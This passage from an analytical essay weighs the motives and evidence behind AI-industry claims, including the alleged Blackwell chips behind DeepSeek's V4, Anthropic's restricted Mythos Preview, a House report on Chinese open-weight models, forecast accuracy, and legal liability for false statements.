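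Two pieces of evidence on that question don't depend on Anthropic. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He was speaking against his own interest, since he was letting Washington know that the controls were hurting him. Developers' later spending also fits Amodei's view that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for compute. Together they are good evidence that the controls slowed DeepSeek, but they don't show that the delay was worth the lost sales or the boost to Huawei.

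### The allegation about V4's chips

In February 2026, two months before DeepSeek released V4, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bans from export to China (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official believed the chips were at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them.

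An earlier report by the technology outlet The Information was more specific about the route, describing thousands of chips that had been taken apart abroad and brought into China, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The table lists the public statements on both reports and what each speaker could gain.

| Party | Response | Possible gain |
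|---|---|---|
| US official | Said DeepSeek used Blackwell chips | Unknown, because the official was anonymous |
| DeepSeek | Did not respond to either report | Avoiding sanctions, and credit for using Huawei chips |
| Nvidia | Told The Information it had seen no evidence and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched"; declined to comment to Reuters | Avoiding tighter controls and questions about its sales |
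| Chris McGuire, former White House official | Told Reuters that the case showed the danger of exporting any AI chips to China | Support for stricter controls |

Nvidia and DeepSeek would probably have responded the same way whether or not the allegation was true, so their responses should barely change a reader's belief in it. The official's statement deserves somewhat more weight, because governments can have intelligence that outsiders lack. But the official is anonymous, and so risks little by being wrong and has motives that readers can't judge.

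The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the chips it had used. Accepting that prediction makes the allegation harder to test, because a lack of such signs would no longer count against it. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that numerical patterns in the published weights of V4-Flash matched Blackwell hardware. This supports the allegation but doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained the model on those chips. Anyone with the weights can repeat the analysis, so its value doesn't depend on the official's motives.

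Evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips would not show that anyone smuggled them. China Money Network quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", so a customer in Shenzhen could legally rent chips in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, seven months after V4 came out. The smuggling allegation therefore depends on the official's claim that the chips were in Inner Mongolia, and nobody has published evidence for that claim.

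*The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. Lying to Congress is a crime, so this statement is more credible than a comment to a reporter. But it covers only Nvidia's own conduct, and a reseller could have sent chips to China without any violation by Nvidia.

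### Mythos Preview and the share sale

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and filed for a share sale later that year. Critics say the restriction was promotion. They argue that by describing the model as too dangerous for general release, Anthropic told investors it was ahead, while most customers could not check this. Anthropic also favours regulation of advanced AI, and fear of such a model strengthens the case for regulation.

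The restriction is weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, even though Anthropic gave up sales and offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. To meet Spence's condition for a costly signal, the restriction would have to cost a company with an ordinary model more than it could gain by pretending. For a hypothetical company worth $500 billion, a 0.1% rise in value is worth $500 million to shareholders, which could exceed the lost sales of one model over a short period. The period was short in Anthropic's case, because in June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards.

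A better reply is that Anthropic let outsiders use the model and could not control what all of them said. Curl's lead maintainer, for example, was publicly unimpressed. The partners received free use of the model, but the UK's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI also found a real improvement in its hacking ability.

The evidence therefore supports the main capability claim but does not settle the motive. Anthropic may have worried about attacks and also welcomed the publicity. The motive matters little to someone deciding how quickly to repair software. Judging whether the restriction was necessary would require separate evidence about what attackers could have done with the model that they could not already do with others.

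### The House report on Chinese open models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The investigation covered the models' origins, data and training, and whether their developers had copied American models without permission. The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

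The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* adds that the chairmen want government agencies to use products from American open-weight developers, and want those developers to have access to federal computing resources.

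These proposals would favour American makers of open-weight models. The Jerusalem Post names Meta, Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines, and Amazon joined them when it released Ergo 11 days after the report. Companies that sell closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, could also gain if their customers lost access to cheap Chinese alternatives. The industry had already asked for similar help. *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (Prior, 2026) reports that 25 technology companies signed an open letter in July arguing that US leadership depended on an open-model ecosystem.

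This looks like one of Yandle's coalitions, with security officials as the Baptists and suppliers as the bootleggers. The chairmen also have political interests, since warnings about China appeal to many voters. But some of their evidence doesn't depend on any of these groups. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, although OpenRouter covers only part of the market. The companies the committees investigated had also chosen Chinese models for their own business, and had no obvious reason to overstate the models' quality to critics in Congress.

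In the chairmen's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) states that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" the American frontier in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example is a model from Zhipu (Z.ai). In September 2026, an unnamed American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. By that measure, the gap is five months, hardly less than six, and American models had also improved in the meantime.

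The unnamed developer may compete with Zhipu, which would give it mixed motives. Praising a rival's model could drive away customers, but it could also persuade Congress to restrict that rival. NIST, the US standards institute, is outside the industry and found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. This finding supports the concern, but it compares the model only with other open-weight models, not with Mythos Preview.

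Yandle's advice to look at the details applies here too. The chairmen warn that anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in compute. The same is true of an American open-weight model with similar abilities, so this can't justify replacing Chinese models with American ones. The chairmen's other concerns, such as hidden behaviour and dependence on suppliers that Beijing can influence, do depend on where a model comes from. Those claims need evidence if the government is to favour domestic suppliers.

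They also compare the models with Huawei equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove from American networks. But the foreword says replacing a model can take months of work, which suggests a smaller cost for AI, although finding every modified copy may be harder than finding equipment.

### The interests of critics, evaluators and governments

People who dispute a company's claims also have interests. Most of the researchers who criticised the Chatbot Arena ranking worked for Cohere, whose models compete in it. SemiAnalysis, which disputed the popular account of DeepSeek's cost, sells research on the subject. Evaluators may need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Safety organisations may find it easier to raise money when AI seems dangerous, and professional sceptics have reputations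 to protect. All of them deserve the same treatment as a company, which means using their motives to decide which claims to check and then judging those claims on the evidence.

A government can have conflicting interests. The US restricts chip exports for security reasons, but it also takes 25% of the revenue from permitted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to China Money Network. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that the White House held back to avoid increasing tensions before a meeting with President Xi. The absence of a sanction is therefore weak evidence that officials found nothing wrong.

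In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive after dismissing him. PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026) quotes President Trump saying the board had done "what we wanted them to do". An administration so closely involved with a company isn't a neutral source on whether that company's chips reach China.

### Do interested parties exaggerate?

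Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, examined 18 months of forecasts and found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and almost everyone else too cautious. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, made the largest errors, although many readers assume that outsiders are more realistic than people who profit from AI. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

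| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, by METR's measure | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
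| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were more optimistic than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The last outcome is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, although he had a financial interest as an investor in AI.

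Todd suggests a simple correction to company leaders' forecasts. When they said something would happen within six months, it usually took between six and 18. Readers would have done better to allow up to three times as long than to dismiss the forecasts altogether.

The result has limits. Todd writes about how soon advanced AI will arrive, so he has an interest in showing that people underestimate it, though he also scored his own forecasts and reported large misses. One unexpectedly fast trend made many of the forecasts wrong at once, so they are not independent tests. In a slow period, the same company leaders could look much too optimistic and the superforecasters about right. Two of the measures are benchmark scores, which can rise faster than useful ability, but the revenue and the mathematics result don't have that weakness. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect little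 effect on employment and economic output by now.

Todd's scoring is good evidence against dismissing a prediction because the speaker profits from AI, but it doesn't show that companies describe their current products fairly. A leader can be nearly right about what AI will do next year even if their company compares its model with an outdated rival in a press release.

### What legal liability adds

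A claim is more credible when the speaker could be sued or fined if it is false. In the US, Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements about important facts in connection with the sale of shares, but investors who sue must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter about the document a company files before a public share sale. If that document contains an important falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive.

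A specific figure in Anthropic's filing therefore deserves more weight than the same figure in a blog post. In the Bayes example, if liability lowered the chance of a false announcement from 0.8 to 0.3, belief after the announcement would be 0.56 instead of 0.33. The research spending figures in MiniMax's and Z.ai's prospectuses also deserve more weight, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risks in Hong Kong.

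The Federal Trade Commission oversees claims made to customers and expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. In September 2024 the commission acted against DoNotPay, which had promoted its online service as "the world's first robot lawyer". It alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The settlement, which became final in 2025, also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

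The case shows that a company can break the law by making an untested claim about AI ability, even without proof that it knew the claim was false. But $193,000 would not deter a company worth billions of dollars. The rules also leave a lot of room for exaggeration, because courts usually treat vague praise, such as "our most intelligent model", as something no reasonable buyer relies on.

Leaving out bad results is often legal too. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes another statement misleading. A company that reports five wins and doesn't mention 15 losses might therefore avoid liability, but it would be taking a serious risk if it claimed to have won every test it ran.
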